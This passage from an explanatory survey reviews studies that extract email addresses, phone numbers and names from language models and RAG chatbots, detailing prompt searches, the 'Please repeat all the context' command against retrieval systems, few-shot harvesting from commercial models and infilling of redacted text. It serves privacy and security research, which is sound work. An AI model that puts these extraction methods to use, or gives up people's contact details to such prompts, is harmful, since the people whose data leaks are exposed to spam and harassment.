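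Guessing at random from 100 candidates would succeed about 1% of the time, so the last column shows that the model holds a lot of information that an attacker can't easily extract without a shortlist. With 500 candidates, the attack still succeeded 51% of the time on the court cases and 34% on the emails. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the court cases and emails leak more than the reviews because they are more structured and repeat the same details in similar sentences.

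The attacker's list also becomes less reliable as it gets longer. On the court cases, about half of the details in the first 500,000 tokens of output were real. By 4 million tokens, the attacker had recovered more of the answer key, but only about 30% of the details were real.

Their reconstruction method uses the text on both sides of the blank, while the baseline gives the model only the words before it and takes the most likely continuation. The later text matters because emails often name the recipient in the first line, where little comes before the blank. The team first had a public model fill in the other blanks. They then sampled 64 candidates from the target model, put each into the whole sentence, and kept the one that gave the sentence the lowest perplexity. For the emails, this raised the success rate on GPT-2 Medium from 0.67% to 7.26%. When the right answer was among the candidates,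 the method chose it about 70% of the time. Most failures happened because the model never generated the right name.

Larger models usually leaked more, but on the court cases, reconstruction succeeded 18.3% of the time with GPT-2 Large and 13.1% with GPT-2 XL, which is twice the size.

All the reconstruction results are for people's names, and the extraction figures in the table seem to be too, since the paper discusses email addresses and phone numbers separately as "other" classes. So the 23% is a poor guide to phone numbers. A name is short and occurs in many contexts, and a model that has only partly learned a court case may still get the applicant's name right.

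### Searching for the most productive prompts

*Private Investigator* (Keum, Shin and colleagues, 2025) searches for effective prompts instead of guessing with an empty prompt or a stock phrase like "Please call us at". The attacker can't see the target's training data, so the search runs on a surrogate, a public model whose training data the attacker can check.

The search starts by using each token in the surrogate's vocabulary as a prompt. The software generates 200 texts from each token and counts the identifiers that occur in the surrogate's training data. It keeps the top 1% of tokens and generates another 2,000 texts from each. The most productive token becomes the first prompt. For each further prompt, the software picks the candidate whose internal vector in the surrogate is least similar to the average of those already chosen, because the next most productive token would probably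 yield many of the same identifiers. If several candidates are about equally dissimilar, it takes the most productive, and it stops at 20 prompts.

The attack on the target then runs for 100 rounds of 2,000 texts each. Before each round, the software picks the prompt with the highest score:

S(x) = √(ln N ÷ nₓ) − c × Pₓ

N is the number of rounds so far and nₓ is the number that used prompt x, so the first term favours prompts that have been used less. Pₓ is the average perplexity of the identifiers that prompt x has produced, rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the second term favours prompts whose identifiers look memorised. The constant c, set to 4, balances the two terms.

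The targets were GPT-2 and GPT-Neo in versions with 117 and 125 million parameters, Apple's OpenELM with about 270 million, and Microsoft's Phi-2 with 2.7 billion. Keum and colleagues fine-tuned each on the Enron emails and, separately, on emails from a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list. They compared their prompts with four earlier methods, and every method got 200,000 texts. Here are the verified counts for Enron, with the best of the four rivals in each case and the better of two versions of the new attack:

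| Target model | Emails, best rival | Emails, *Private Investigator* | Phones, best rival | Phones, *Private Investigator* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2,427 | 2,475 | 1,407 | 1,441 |
| GPT-Neo | 2,477 | 2,513 | 1,946 | 2,008 |
| OpenELM | 5,568 | 5,294 | 2,366 | 2,433 |
| Phi-2 | 5,732 | 6,079 | 2,505 | 2,954 |

In their paper's summary, Keum and colleagues report gains of up to 1,254 email addresses and 634 phone numbers. Both figures come from Phi-2 and compare the new attack with the weakest of the four rivals. Against the strongest, the gains are 347 email addresses and 449 phone numbers. On the other three models, the new prompts extracted 2 to 3% more phone numbers, and on OpenELM they extracted fewer email addresses than an older method.

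The Enron results have a further problem. The attacker was supposed to know nothing about the target's private text, but the surrogate, GPT-Neo, had already trained on the Enron emails in The Pile. The mailing-list results are a fairer test and show small gains, with 872 addresses against 846 on Phi-2, and 163 phone numbers against 151.

The rival method closest to a context prompt starts from snippets of web text that came just before an email address or phone number. On Phi-2 it found 5,732 Enron addresses, compared with 4,825 for a method that starts with no text. But on the other three models, the method with no starting text found more addresses and more phone numbers. This is probably because a model fine-tuned on emails writes emails whatever the prompt, and 84% of the Enron training emails contain a name, address or phone number. Context prompts should be more useful against a general-purpose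 model, which could otherwise write about anything.

In the search, one-token prompts found more identifiers than prompts of two or three tokens. Keum and colleagues think that longer prompts confine the model to fewer contexts, which helps an attacker who wants one particular identifier but not one who wants to collect as many as possible.

Ordinary settings can matter as much as clever prompts. Two of the competing methods start from what is effectively an empty prompt, but one extracted 2,477 addresses from GPT-Neo and the other 1,393, presumably because they sample differently. The elaborate rule for choosing prompts added only 98 addresses and one phone number on GPT-Neo compared with using all 20 prompts equally.

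Each of these counts is also a minimum. When Keum and colleagues ran their attack on GPT-Neo with two versions of the surrogate, 1,884 addresses appeared in both runs, but each run found about 600 that the other missed. Generating a million texts instead of 200,000 raised the total to about 4,000, by which point new addresses had become rare.

### Why the same archive gives 54 or 9,000

Huang and colleagues recovered at most 54 identifiers from the Enron emails, or 1.4% of their answer key. Keum and colleagues recovered about 9,000 email addresses and phone numbers from Phi-2, or nearly 10% of theirs. The leak rates differ by a factor of about seven, and the counts differ by far more.

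Differences in method explain much of the gap. Huang and colleagues kept only 1,000 candidates, while Keum and colleagues checked all 200,000 texts, each up to 256 tokens long. Keum and colleagues also had a much larger answer key, with 75,307 addresses and 19,228 phone numbers, so a string had many more chances to match. Phi-2, which has more than twenty times as many parameters as the small GPT-2, leaked the most addresses even though it was fine-tuned on the archive for one pass and the other models for four.

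For the same reasons, neither percentage predicts how much a large commercial model would leak. In these experiments, the model learns the private archive last, often as the only text in that stage of training. In a commercial model's original training, one company's emails would be a tiny part of the training data, and developers usually train the model afterwards to act as an assistant and refuse some requests. The model's greater size would tend to increase the leak, while dilution and refusals would tend to reduce it. An experiment on a small fine-tuned model can't show which effect is larger. Such an experiment is closer to the case of a company that fine-tunes a small open model on its own emails and then lets outsiders query it.

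### Chat systems that put documents in the prompt

Most companies that connect a chatbot to their documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) rather than a kNN-LM. In RAG, a search program finds the documents closest to the user's question and inserts them into the prompt, where the model can copy from them.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, built such a system on the Enron emails, with two emails retrieved per question. The attacker's prompt has two parts. The first is a context prompt such as "Please call me at", which serves as a search query to retrieve emails containing phone numbers. The second is a command, "Please repeat all the context", which gets the model to copy out those emails. They tested the attack on three models with safety training. With 250 prompts, it extracted 107 identifiers from Llama-7b-chat, 256 from Llama-13b-chat and 205 from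 the commercial model GPT-3.5-turbo.

That is up to one identifier per prompt, without ranking or access to probabilities. But the 250 prompts retrieved only 322 different emails out of about half a million, because similar phrases retrieve similar emails. The search step therefore limits this attack, and an attacker with more varied queries could presumably reach much more of the archive. The number of identifiers stayed about the same when the number of emails retrieved per prompt increased from one to four.

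These counts also vary considerably. In a separate comparison of search models, Zeng and colleagues got 80 identifiers from Llama-7b-chat with the same search model, rather than 107. Changing only the randomness of the sampling moved the count between 104 and 152. The 13-billion-parameter Llama had a higher count than GPT-3.5, but this may mean little, especially since GPT-3.5 copied text for more of the prompts (129 against 117). A single email with a long contact list can add many identifiers. *ALDEN* (2026), which also sends 250 queries to a system built on the Enron emails, allows for this by measuring the share of queries that leak anything as well as the total.

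Leakage also depends on how the system stores the documents. Some newer systems first turn them into a graph of entities, such as people and companies, and the relationships between them. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that two such systems leaked significantly more phone numbers and email addresses from the Enron emails than plain retrieval did. Most of the text they repeated word for word came from descriptions written for the graph, not from the original emails. The paper's explanation is that sorting text into separate facts makes those facts easier to extract. This is consistent with its results on medical dialogues, where the targets were less like single items and the graph systems showed no similar increase.

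Zeng and colleagues also tested whether retrieval affects what a model leaks from its own training data. They sent 5,000 prompts like "My phone number is" to the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-Neo, which was trained on The Pile, a dataset that includes the Enron emails.

| Text added to the prompt | Emails from training data | Phones from training data | URLs from training data |
|---|---|---|---|
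| None | 245 | 27 | 34 |
| 50 tokens of random characters | 62 | 17 | 24 |
| Retrieved Wikipedia passages | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Retrieved mailing-list emails | 4 | 17 | 21 |

They concluded that retrieval protects training data because the model relies on the retrieved text instead. With Wikipedia in the datastore, the protection looks nearly complete. But with mailing-list emails, the model also leaked 65 phone numbers and 66 URLs from the datastore, so the total number of leaked phone numbers rose from 27 to 82.

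The second row of the table gives a reason to doubt the explanation. Random characters removed three quarters of the leaked email addresses, even though they gave the model no content to rely on. Perhaps any text in front of the prompt would reduce the leaks, and retrieved passages work better than 50 random tokens partly because they are longer.

Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, tested this with a length-matched control. They held ten-turn conversations with GPT-J and two Pythia models, all trained on The Pile, and supplied either Wikipedia passages that matched the attacker's message or passages drawn at random. When the system cleared the conversation after each turn, random passages produced 91 to 99.5% of the reduction that retrieval did, so nearly all of the protection came from adding text to the prompt, regardless of its content. When the system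 kept the conversation, random passages accounted for 47 to 78% of the reduction, though those results were noisier.

Khaderi and colleagues didn't count an identifier as a leak if it was already in the model's input. Each conversation opened with the first twelve words of a real Enron message, which contained about four email addresses on average. Copied identifiers made up between 29% and 53% of the apparent leaks in the main experiment, and nearly all of them came from that opening.

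The remaining leakage depended heavily on how much conversation history the system kept. With retrieval on, Pythia-12B leaked an average of 0.33 identifiers per conversation when the system cleared the history after each turn, and 1.16 when it kept everything. Keeping only the previous turn raised the average to about the same level as keeping everything.

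## Verified counts on pretrained models

A pretrained model has completed its original training but has not been trained further on a private archive. Makhlouf and colleagues gave one such model, the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, 5,000 prompts like "to obtain more comprehensive support, please send an email to". Its output contained about 1,632 distinct strings in the format of an email address, but only 27 matched an address in the Enron emails in its training data. Of 939 distinct strings in the format of a phone number, 15 matched a number in those emails.

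### Checking the strings against The Pile

The experiment tested seven models trained on The Pile: Pythia (70M, 160M, 410M and 1.4B parameters), GPT-Neo (125M and 1.3B) and GPT-J (6B). The team ran each model with three prompt styles, three times per style, using a different random seed for sampling each time. The 63 runs used 5,000 prompts each, produced 315,000 outputs in total, and took 45.5 hours of processing on two graphics cards.

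The team limited the answer key to identifiers that appear in both the original Enron archive and The Pile's processed copy. The processing had dropped some messages, so a key built from the original alone would have included identifiers missing from the models' training data. The final key has 86,689 email addresses and 27,262 phone numbers.

A string that isn't in this key may still be real. The Pile contains millions of email addresses outside the Enron emails, and if GPT-Neo had copied one from a software manual, the count would have excluded it. The paper's statement that "only 27 of 1,632 email-like strings were real" goes beyond the evidence, which shows that at least 27 were real. Nobody checked how many of the other 1,605 belong to someone.

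The gap also affects how to interpret the 245 email addresses and 27 phone numbers that Zeng and colleagues reported earlier from the same model with the same number of prompts. Those counts were the no-retrieval baseline for their experiment on retrieval. They describe the prompts but don't mention checking the resulting strings against the Enron emails. Makhlouf and colleagues reused the prompts, checked the results, and found about a ninth as many verified addresses as Zeng and colleagues had reported.

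It isn't clear what the 245 addresses are, but they probably include many that were never in the Enron emails. There are far too many for them all to be verified Enron addresses at the rate Makhlouf and colleagues found, but far fewer than the 1,632 strings that merely had the right format. The counts wouldn't match exactly anyway, because the two teams probably sampled differently and Makhlouf and colleagues mixed the email and phone prompts within each run. The 27 phone numbers may be more reliable, since the later experiment verified 15, give or take 10. If many of the addresses were invented, their near disappearance when Zeng and colleagues added retrieved passages may be partly due to the model writing fewer addresses of any kind.

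### A blank header works better than a request

One of the three prompt styles used the 813 stock sentences that Zeng and colleagues released. Another used an email header with lines such as "From:", "To:" and "Subject:" left blank. The third used the first twelve words of a real training email that contained an identifier from the key. An attacker would rarely have those words, and since they come from the start of the message, they may be far from the identifier.

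These are the average verified counts per run of 5,000 prompts:

| Model | Emails, blank header | Emails, stock sentence | Emails, real opening | Phones, blank header | Phones, stock sentence | Phones, real opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7 | 0 | 15 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Pythia-160M | 6 | 0 | 14 | 15 | 1 | 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 88 | 3 | 75 | 45 | 7 | 35 |
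| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 172 | 27 | 163 | 58 | 15 | 58 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 263 | 18 | 184 | 90 | 22 | 74 |
| GPT-J-6B | 374 | 114 | 413 | 76 | 59 | 180 |

Stock sentences that explicitly requested an email address produced far fewer verified addresses than a blank header. GPT-J produced 114 verified addresses after the stock sentences and 374 after the blank header. For Pythia-1.4B, the counts were 18 and 263.

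Makhlouf and colleagues think the header works because it resembles the start of the emails in the training data. The prompt affects what kind of document the model writes next. For any one address, this gives

Pr(address | prompt) = sum over kinds of document d of Pr(d | prompt) × Pr(address | prompt, d)

Suppose a model includes Marta Quill's address in one of every 1,000 outputs it writes in the style of Harbour Lane Books' emails, and never in other text. If 1% of the continuations of a stock sentence read like the shop's emails, her address appears once in 100,000 outputs, and a sample of 5,000 has about a 5% chance of including it. If 80% of the continuations of a blank header read like the shop's emails, the address appears once in 1,250 outputs and the chance rises to about 98%, even though the model has memorised it equally well in both cases.

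The stock sentences are a poor match for office email. Zeng and colleagues describe making such prompts by asking ChatGPT for a hundred sentences similar to "Please email us at". The example about "more comprehensive support" could come from a company's help page, and The Pile has far more web text than Enron email.

Besides resemblance, part of the blank header's advantage may be that the model writes more addresses after it. A header has several fields to fill, and one output can include forwarded messages with more fields. After blank headers, Pythia-1.4B wrote 6,382 distinct addresses in 5,000 outputs. The answer key also favours the header, because it contains only Enron identifiers. If a stock sentence led a model to a real address from a university staff page, that address wouldn't count. The blank header is clearly the better way to get Enron addresses out of these models, but it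 may not be better for getting real addresses in general.

Prompting GPT-J with the openings of real emails yielded only slightly more email addresses than prompting it with blank headers, an average of 413 against 374, with margins of error of 44 and 75. These margins are 95% intervals from only three runs, so they are wide. The difference was clearer for phone numbers, at 180 against 76, with margins of 23 and 17. Perhaps GPT-J had memorised some messages well enough to continue from the opening to the signature, where phone numbers usually are. The smaller models showed no such benefit.

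### Larger models leak more

The four Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, so they are well suited to measuring the effect of size. With blank headers, the number of verified addresses rose with model size, from 1 to 6, 88 and 263. The trend was the same with the other two prompt styles. Makhlouf and colleagues also compared Pythia and GPT-Neo models of similar size and found no consistent difference between the two families.

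They conclude that leakage grows faster than model size, because Pythia-1.4B is about nine times as large as Pythia-160M and leaked about 40 times as many addresses. But the 40-fold ratio depends on the smaller model's count of 6, which has a margin of error of 5. From Pythia-410M to Pythia-1.4B, the number of parameters grows by a factor of 3.4 and the number of verified addresses by a factor of 3.0, which is close to proportional. GPT-J is more than four times as large as Pythia-1.4B but leaked only 1.4 times as many addresses after blank headers. After stock sentences it leaked six times as many, so the growth rate depends a lot on the prompt.

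The larger models' output also contained a higher share of real addresses. After blank headers, 1 of Pythia-70M's 379 addresses (0.3%) was in the key. The share rose to 4.1% for Pythia-1.4B and to 7.5% for GPT-J, which wrote 4,963 addresses. Someone with only GPT-J's list couldn't tell which were the confirmed Enron addresses, but a spammer could write to all of them.

Larger models might do better only because they guess better. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation on longer passages in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave GPT-Neo models and GPT-J the beginnings of passages from The Pile and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. A tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points.

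They then gave the same beginnings to GPT-2 models, which were trained on a different collection of web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages correctly, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The percentages are high because the team deliberately included many passages that occur often in The Pile. GPT-2 also improved little with size, so guessing explains only a small part of the GPT-Neo result. But a company email address is easier to guess than 50 tokens of text, so some of the extra addresses from larger models may be correct guesses.

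Even GPT-J's best averages for one run, 413 email addresses and 180 phone numbers, were only 0.5% and 0.7% of those in the key.

### Repeated identifiers leak most

Across all 63 runs, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 1,843 of the addresses and 1,091 of the phone numbers at least once. They grouped the identifiers in the key by how many times each occurs in the training data:

| Occurrences | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
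|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 1,806 (0.2%) | 8 of 564 (1.4%) |
| 2–3 | 76 of 23,173 (0.3%) | 135 of 8,566 (1.6%) |
| 4–5 | 49 of 15,864 (0.3%) | 64 of 4,323 (1.5%) |
| 6–13 | 189 of 28,192 (0.7%) | 245 of 8,238 (3.0%) |
| 14–49 (phones: 14–45) | 335 of 13,232 (2.5%) | 264 of 4,146 (6.4%) |
| 50 or more (phones: 46 or more) | 1,191 of 4,422 (26.9%) | 375 of 1,425 (26.3%) |

Addresses that occurred at least 50 times were about 160 times as likely to leak as those that occurred once. The exact ratio is uncertain because only three of the addresses that occurred once leaked, but the link between repetition and leakage doesn't depend on those three. The 20% of addresses that occurred 14 or more times account for 83% of those recovered. For phone numbers, the most repeated 20% account for 59%.

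Repetition itself probably explains most of the increase. Repeated email addresses might also be easier to guess, if they belong mostly to employees whose names appear often. But phone numbers, which a model can't infer from a name, show the same steep rise. The nearly constant rate for phone numbers that occur one to five times could partly reflect chance matches.

Carlini and colleagues also found that repeated passages were easier to extract, but their success rate rose steadily with each doubling of the number of copies. For identifiers, the rate barely changed until about five occurrences and then climbed steeply. Carlini and colleagues prompted the model with the text just before each passage, whereas the model in the later study usually had to produce an identifier without the preceding text. Weak memorisation that was detectable with their method could therefore easily go undetected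 in the later study.

Email signatures produce this kind of repetition quickly. Suppose Marta Quill and a supplier exchange ten messages, starting with hers, and each reply quotes the whole conversation so far. The signature on her first message appears in all ten. The one on her second message appears in eight, and those on the other three appear in six, four and two. Marta typed her phone number once, when she set up the signature, but this exchange contains it 30 times. If the archive includes both people's mailboxes, it has 60 copies.

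The repetition also explains why so few identifiers in the key, including just 2% of the addresses, occur only once. Someone who puts a phone number in a single email has a much lower risk than a colleague who sends the same signature every day, at least with these models and prompts.

### Asking commercial models for lawyers and journalists

Researchers don't have the training data of commercial models, so they can't build an answer key for them. *Effective PII Extraction from LLMs through Augmented Few-Shot Learning* (Cheng, Meng and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) used web searches instead. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken.

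The attacker queries the model directly, without fine-tuning it or using a trick to get around its safety training. The attacker asks for the name, email address and phone number of, for example, a lawyer who isn't on a list of people already used. The prompt also includes a few examples of such contacts, formatted as if the model had already supplied them, to show it what kind of answer to give. This technique is called few-shot prompting.

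For each of four professions (lawyers, accountants, doctors and journalists), the team began with 50 real contacts from the web. They preferred contacts published after the model's training data ended, so that the first examples would probably be new to the model. Each query contained six examples. When the model named someone whose details were verified, that person was added to the pool of possible examples. Once 21 people had been added, the software dropped the original contacts and put 16 examples in each query. It also learned from each result which kinds of example tended to produce verified phone numbers, and chose similar ones more often.

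To check an answer, the software first rejected obvious fakes, such as phone numbers with digits in sequence, and generic email addresses that begin with words like "info". It then searched Google for the exact details, and a language model looked for matches on the resulting pages. An answer counted as real if a public page had the name together with the phone number or email address. The team checked some matches by hand.

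They sent 500 queries for each combination of model and profession, or 8,000 in total, and repeated the whole procedure five times. These are the average counts:

| Model | Queries | Verified contacts | Verified with both email and phone | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2,000 | 1,312 | 395 | 65.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2,000 | 981 | 292 | 49.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,000 | 909 | 302 | 45.5% |
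| GPT-3.5 | 2,000 | 710 | 198 | 35.5% |
| All | 8,000 | 3,912 | 1,187 | 48.9% |

Each verified contact cost about 1.2 cents on average. The success rate was highest for journalists, at 57%, and lowest for accountants, at 42%. The paper reports details from 3,912 individuals, but this figure is the sum of the four models' counts, so anyone named by more than one model is counted more than once.

Cheng and colleagues' 49% success rate can't be compared directly with the 27 addresses Makhlouf and colleagues found using 5,000 prompts. Makhlouf and colleagues looked for identifiers from one company's email, while Cheng and colleagues accepted anyone in a large profession whose contact details are on the public web. Many of those people publish their details so that clients or readers can reach them. The 49% isn't a leak rate, because nobody knows how many such contacts were in the training data.

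The web search also shows only that a contact is real, not that the model memorised it. A model that has learned where a lawyer works could generate the email address from the firm's usual format. Cheng and colleagues recognise this, and their software treats a match on name and email alone as a failure when it chooses later examples, but the count of 3,912 includes such matches. Phone numbers are better evidence of memorisation, although some could be a firm's main number, which appears in many places and belongs to no one person.

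The choice of examples made a large difference. For accountants, GPT-4o's success rate was 65.0% with the full method, 51.4% when the software added newly verified people but kept the original examples, and 24.2% when it used only the original examples. Cheng and colleagues conclude that prompts work better the more they resemble the training data, which fits the result with blank email headers. But a growing pool also gives the model more varied examples, and that alone could reduce repeated answers, which the team counted as failures.

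The team later searched the Internet Archive and an older web crawl for the 4,088 answers that had failed the Google check. They found 47 more email addresses and 108 more phone numbers. Of these, 37 addresses and 90 phone numbers came from pages that are no longer accessible.

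## Tests with the exact text that preceded an identifier

The verified counts above come mostly from prompts that any attacker could write, so a low count may only mean that the prompts were poor. The true-prefix test removes much of that doubt. Researchers pick an identifier that they know is in the training data, prompt the model with the text just before it in the original document, and check whether the model writes the identifier next. If a document reads "Returns: Marta Quill, Harbour Lane Books, tel. 202-555-0147", the prompt ends at "tel." and only Marta's number counts as a success.

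*PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) treats tests with the exact preceding text as an upper bound on extraction. It considers them unrealistic as attacks because an attacker would rarely have that text. Someone who does usually has the rest of the document too, and can read the phone number there.

Redacted copies are the exception. If a court orders a company to publish its emails with the contact details blacked out, anyone can read the text around each gap, and a model trained on the original emails might fill in the missing details.

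The test also does not give a true upper bound, because it usually makes only one attempt, with greedy decoding. Nakka and colleagues ran it with GPT-J on the email addresses of 308 people in the Enron emails. One attempt with the preceding 150 tokens recovered 21.5% of the addresses. When they sampled 64 continuations at each of four prefix lengths, the right address appeared at least once for 39.0% of the people. An attacker would still have to work out which of the 256 outputs was right.

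### 483 identifiers checked by hand

The test needs genuine identifiers. The detectors that Subramani and colleagues ran over The Pile combine search patterns with rules for discarding false matches. The rules discard a ten-digit string if a word like "ISBN", "patent" or "tracking" appears in the 20 characters before it, if the text before it contains few letters, or if its area code doesn't exist. They also discard placeholders such as 1234567890. Even so, only about 30% of the strings flagged as phone numbers that the team checked were correct, compared with almost none for the best earlier detectors.

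An answer key built only by pattern matching could therefore consist mostly of numbers that aren't phone numbers. A model that wrote a common programming constant in its usual place would then seem to have leaked a phone number.

The hand check left 483 genuine email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet). The team gave six Pythia models up to 80 tokens of the text before each one. Pythia-6.9B reproduced 13.6% of the identifiers exactly, and Pythia-160M reproduced 2.7%. The paper's percentages correspond to 13 identifiers for the smallest model, then 32, 40, 53, 62 and 66 as size increases. Most of the growth occurred among the smaller models, and the fivefold increase from 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters added only 13 identifiers. Only six of the 66 were phone numbers, so the 13.6% mainly reflects email and IP addresses.

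To study prefix length and training time, the team used a score that gives credit for near misses:

similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the true identifier)

Edit distance is the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn the output into the true identifier. If the model writes 202-555-0192 instead of 202-555-0147, two of the twelve characters are wrong and the score is 0.83.

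Pythia-6.9B's average score rose with the length of the prefix, but it was already 0.34 with 10 tokens. Subramani and colleagues conclude that short prompts are enough to make models repeat personal information. The score can't support that, because a wrong phone number with the right area code or a wrong email address that ends in ".com" also raises the average.

The average score barely changed between training step 70,000, about halfway, and the final step, 143,000, although the paper's summary lists more training among the things that increase memorisation. Pythia goes through The Pile only about once, so at the halfway point it had not yet seen about half of the documents. If the score depended mainly on having seen the tested document, it should have risen substantially in the second half. Much of the score probably comes from identifiers that also occur in other documents, or from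 partial matches that need no memorisation.

### Translating and rewording the prefix

Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested whether extraction requires the original words or only their meaning. They took 16,700 English web passages from The Pile, each followed by an email address, a phone number or a Twitter handle, and used 200 tokens of context. A language model translated the passages into French, Italian, Spanish and German, keeping the layout. Other models paraphrased them in all five languages, changing vocabulary, sentence structure and the order in which people and things appear.

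The tests covered seven models. GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-Neo were trained mostly on English. Two Llama 3.2 models and two Qwen2.5 models are multilingual, and their developers haven't published the training data. The table adds the three types of identifier together and averages over the four other languages.

| Model | Identifiers from the English original | Translation, as share of that number | English paraphrase | Paraphrase in another language |
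|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | 910 | 27% | 27% | 6% |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 1,392 | 21% | 24% | 5% |
| GPT-J-6B | 2,241 | 24% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 668 | 52% | 18% | 8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,265 | 59% | 19% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 907 | 58% | 29% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,204 | 57% | 28% | 9% |

With the original English, GPT-J completed 13.4% of the passages, close to Pythia-6.9B's 13.6%, although the two tests had different mixes of identifiers.

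When the preceding text was translated, the multilingual models produced more than half as many identifiers as they did with the original. For individual identifier types and languages, the ratio ranged from 4% for phone numbers to 91% for Twitter handles. These figures compare totals, which may include identifiers that leaked in French but not in English, so the share of English leaks that also occurred after translation could be lower.

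Nazare and colleagues conclude that a faithful translation preserves leaks better than a paraphrase does, even when the paraphrase is in English, but this holds only for the four multilingual models. The three English-centred models lost about three quarters of their leaks under both translation and paraphrasing.

A model could also pass the translation test because it had trained on the translated text. The team searched the web for 200 translated passages of each type and found no matches, but they didn't check whether the identifiers appear on French or Italian pages. A model might also guess a Twitter handle that resembles its owner's name, since translation leaves the name unchanged. Phone numbers are better evidence. Llama-3.2-3B gave 388 after the English originals and still gave 111 after the French translations.

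The drop under paraphrase may partly reflect where the prompt ends, because reordering a passage can leave it ending where a phone number would be odd. Something similar may have happened with the German translations. GPT-J wrote a phone number after 233 of the 3,000 German phone prompts, compared with 1,326 to 1,609 in the other three languages.

Some of the paraphrases were also poor. The Spanish and Italian ones averaged between 41 and 54 out of 100 on an automatic score for preserved meaning. The German ones scored about 91, but they still produced only 96 identifiers from Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 564 for the plain German translations. Bad paraphrasing therefore can't explain most of the loss.

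### What the middle layers show

The team also looked inside the multilingual models for a reason why translation works. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token. Nazare and colleagues took the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the identifier is due, and compared it with the vector for the English original:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

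Here a and b are the two vectors. The result is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

For the email passages in Qwen2.5-7B, similarity averaged over all layers was 0.68 for translations into French, Italian and Spanish, 0.55 for English paraphrases, and 0.42 for paraphrases in the other languages. The three groups ranked in the same order by leaks. Similarity was highest in the middle layers and, in the Qwen models, fell sharply in the last few, where a model predicts the next word in the language of the prompt. Nazare and colleagues call the overlap a "cross-lingual bridge" and think it lets a prompt in one language elicit a string that the model learned in another.

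The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The averages cover all the passages, including the large majority whose identifiers never leaked, so they may only show that these models represent any text and its translation in similar ways. Similarity also doesn't predict which model leaks most after translation. Similarity stayed below 0.4 in both Llama models, yet Llama-3.2-3B kept a slightly larger share of its leaks than either Qwen model. A stronger test would be to alter the middle layers and check whether the leaks stop.

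### Using the text after the gap

The models above generate text from left to right, so the test uses only the text before the identifier. Someone with a redacted copy also has the text after it. Lukas and colleagues used the following text to choose among candidates, but their model still generated each candidate from left to right.

Diffusion language models can directly use the text both before and after a blank to fill it in. During training, they learn to restore randomly hidden tokens from the rest of the text. To generate text, they start with a row of blanks and fill in one or more at a time, in any order.

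Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, fine-tuned two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 10,000 Enron messages for five passes. They then took 100-token extracts, showed the model 50 of the tokens, and hid the rest, including at least one identifier. They repeated the test on Enron messages that they had left out of the fine-tuning. These are the shares of hidden identifiers that LLaDA recovered:

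| Text shown | Email addresses, seen | Email addresses, unseen | Phone numbers, seen | Phone numbers, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 tokens | 1.95% | 0.12% | 1.75% | 0.05% |
| Last 50 tokens | 2.20% | 0.00% | 1.43% | 0.09% |
| First 25 and last 25 | 6.33% | 0.11% | 4.56% | 0.05% |
| Middle 50 tokens | 2.71% | 0.05% | 4.56% | 0.16% |

The unseen messages come from the same company as the seen ones and have the same address formats and area codes. LLaDA recovered almost nothing from the unseen messages, so guessing explains very little of what it recovered from the seen ones.

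Showing both ends recovered three times as many email addresses as showing the first half. This could be because the identifiers were closer to visible text or because they had visible text on both sides. With only the first half visible, an identifier may be up to 50 tokens from any visible text, and the model has to fill in everything between. With both ends visible, it is never more than 25 tokens away. In the last row of the table, the hidden tokens are also at most 25 tokens from visible text, but that text is on one side only. The recovery rate for email addresses in that row is lower, at 2.71%, so having text on both sides did help. For phone numbers, the rates in these two rows are equal, so distance could account for the whole gain.

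Wang and Asokan then simulated a redacted copy by hiding only the identifier. LLaDA filled in 40.5% of the email addresses and 28.9% of the phone numbers, while Dream filled in 10.8% and 35.8%, respectively. Before fine-tuning, neither model filled in more than 2.1% of either type.

A real redaction could be harder to fill. In the experiment, the model can infer the identifier's length from the number of hidden tokens, while a black bar of fixed width would conceal it. The model may also have guessed some of the email addresses, though probably not the phone numbers, from Enron's standard format, since the owner's name often appears next to the gap. The comparison with unseen messages would show whether the model guessed them, but it covers only the four arrangements in the table.

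Diffusion models don't seem to leak more than left-to-right models overall. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a left-to-right model of similar size, on the same emails. Given the text right up to the identifier, it produced 35.9% of the email addresses, while the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream produced 16.3% and 2.9%. LLaMA-2's figure rose to 49.9% when the team sampled 16 candidates and used the text after the gap to pick one, as Lukas and colleagues had done. A redacted copy is therefore at least as useful against a left-to-right model as against a diffusion model.

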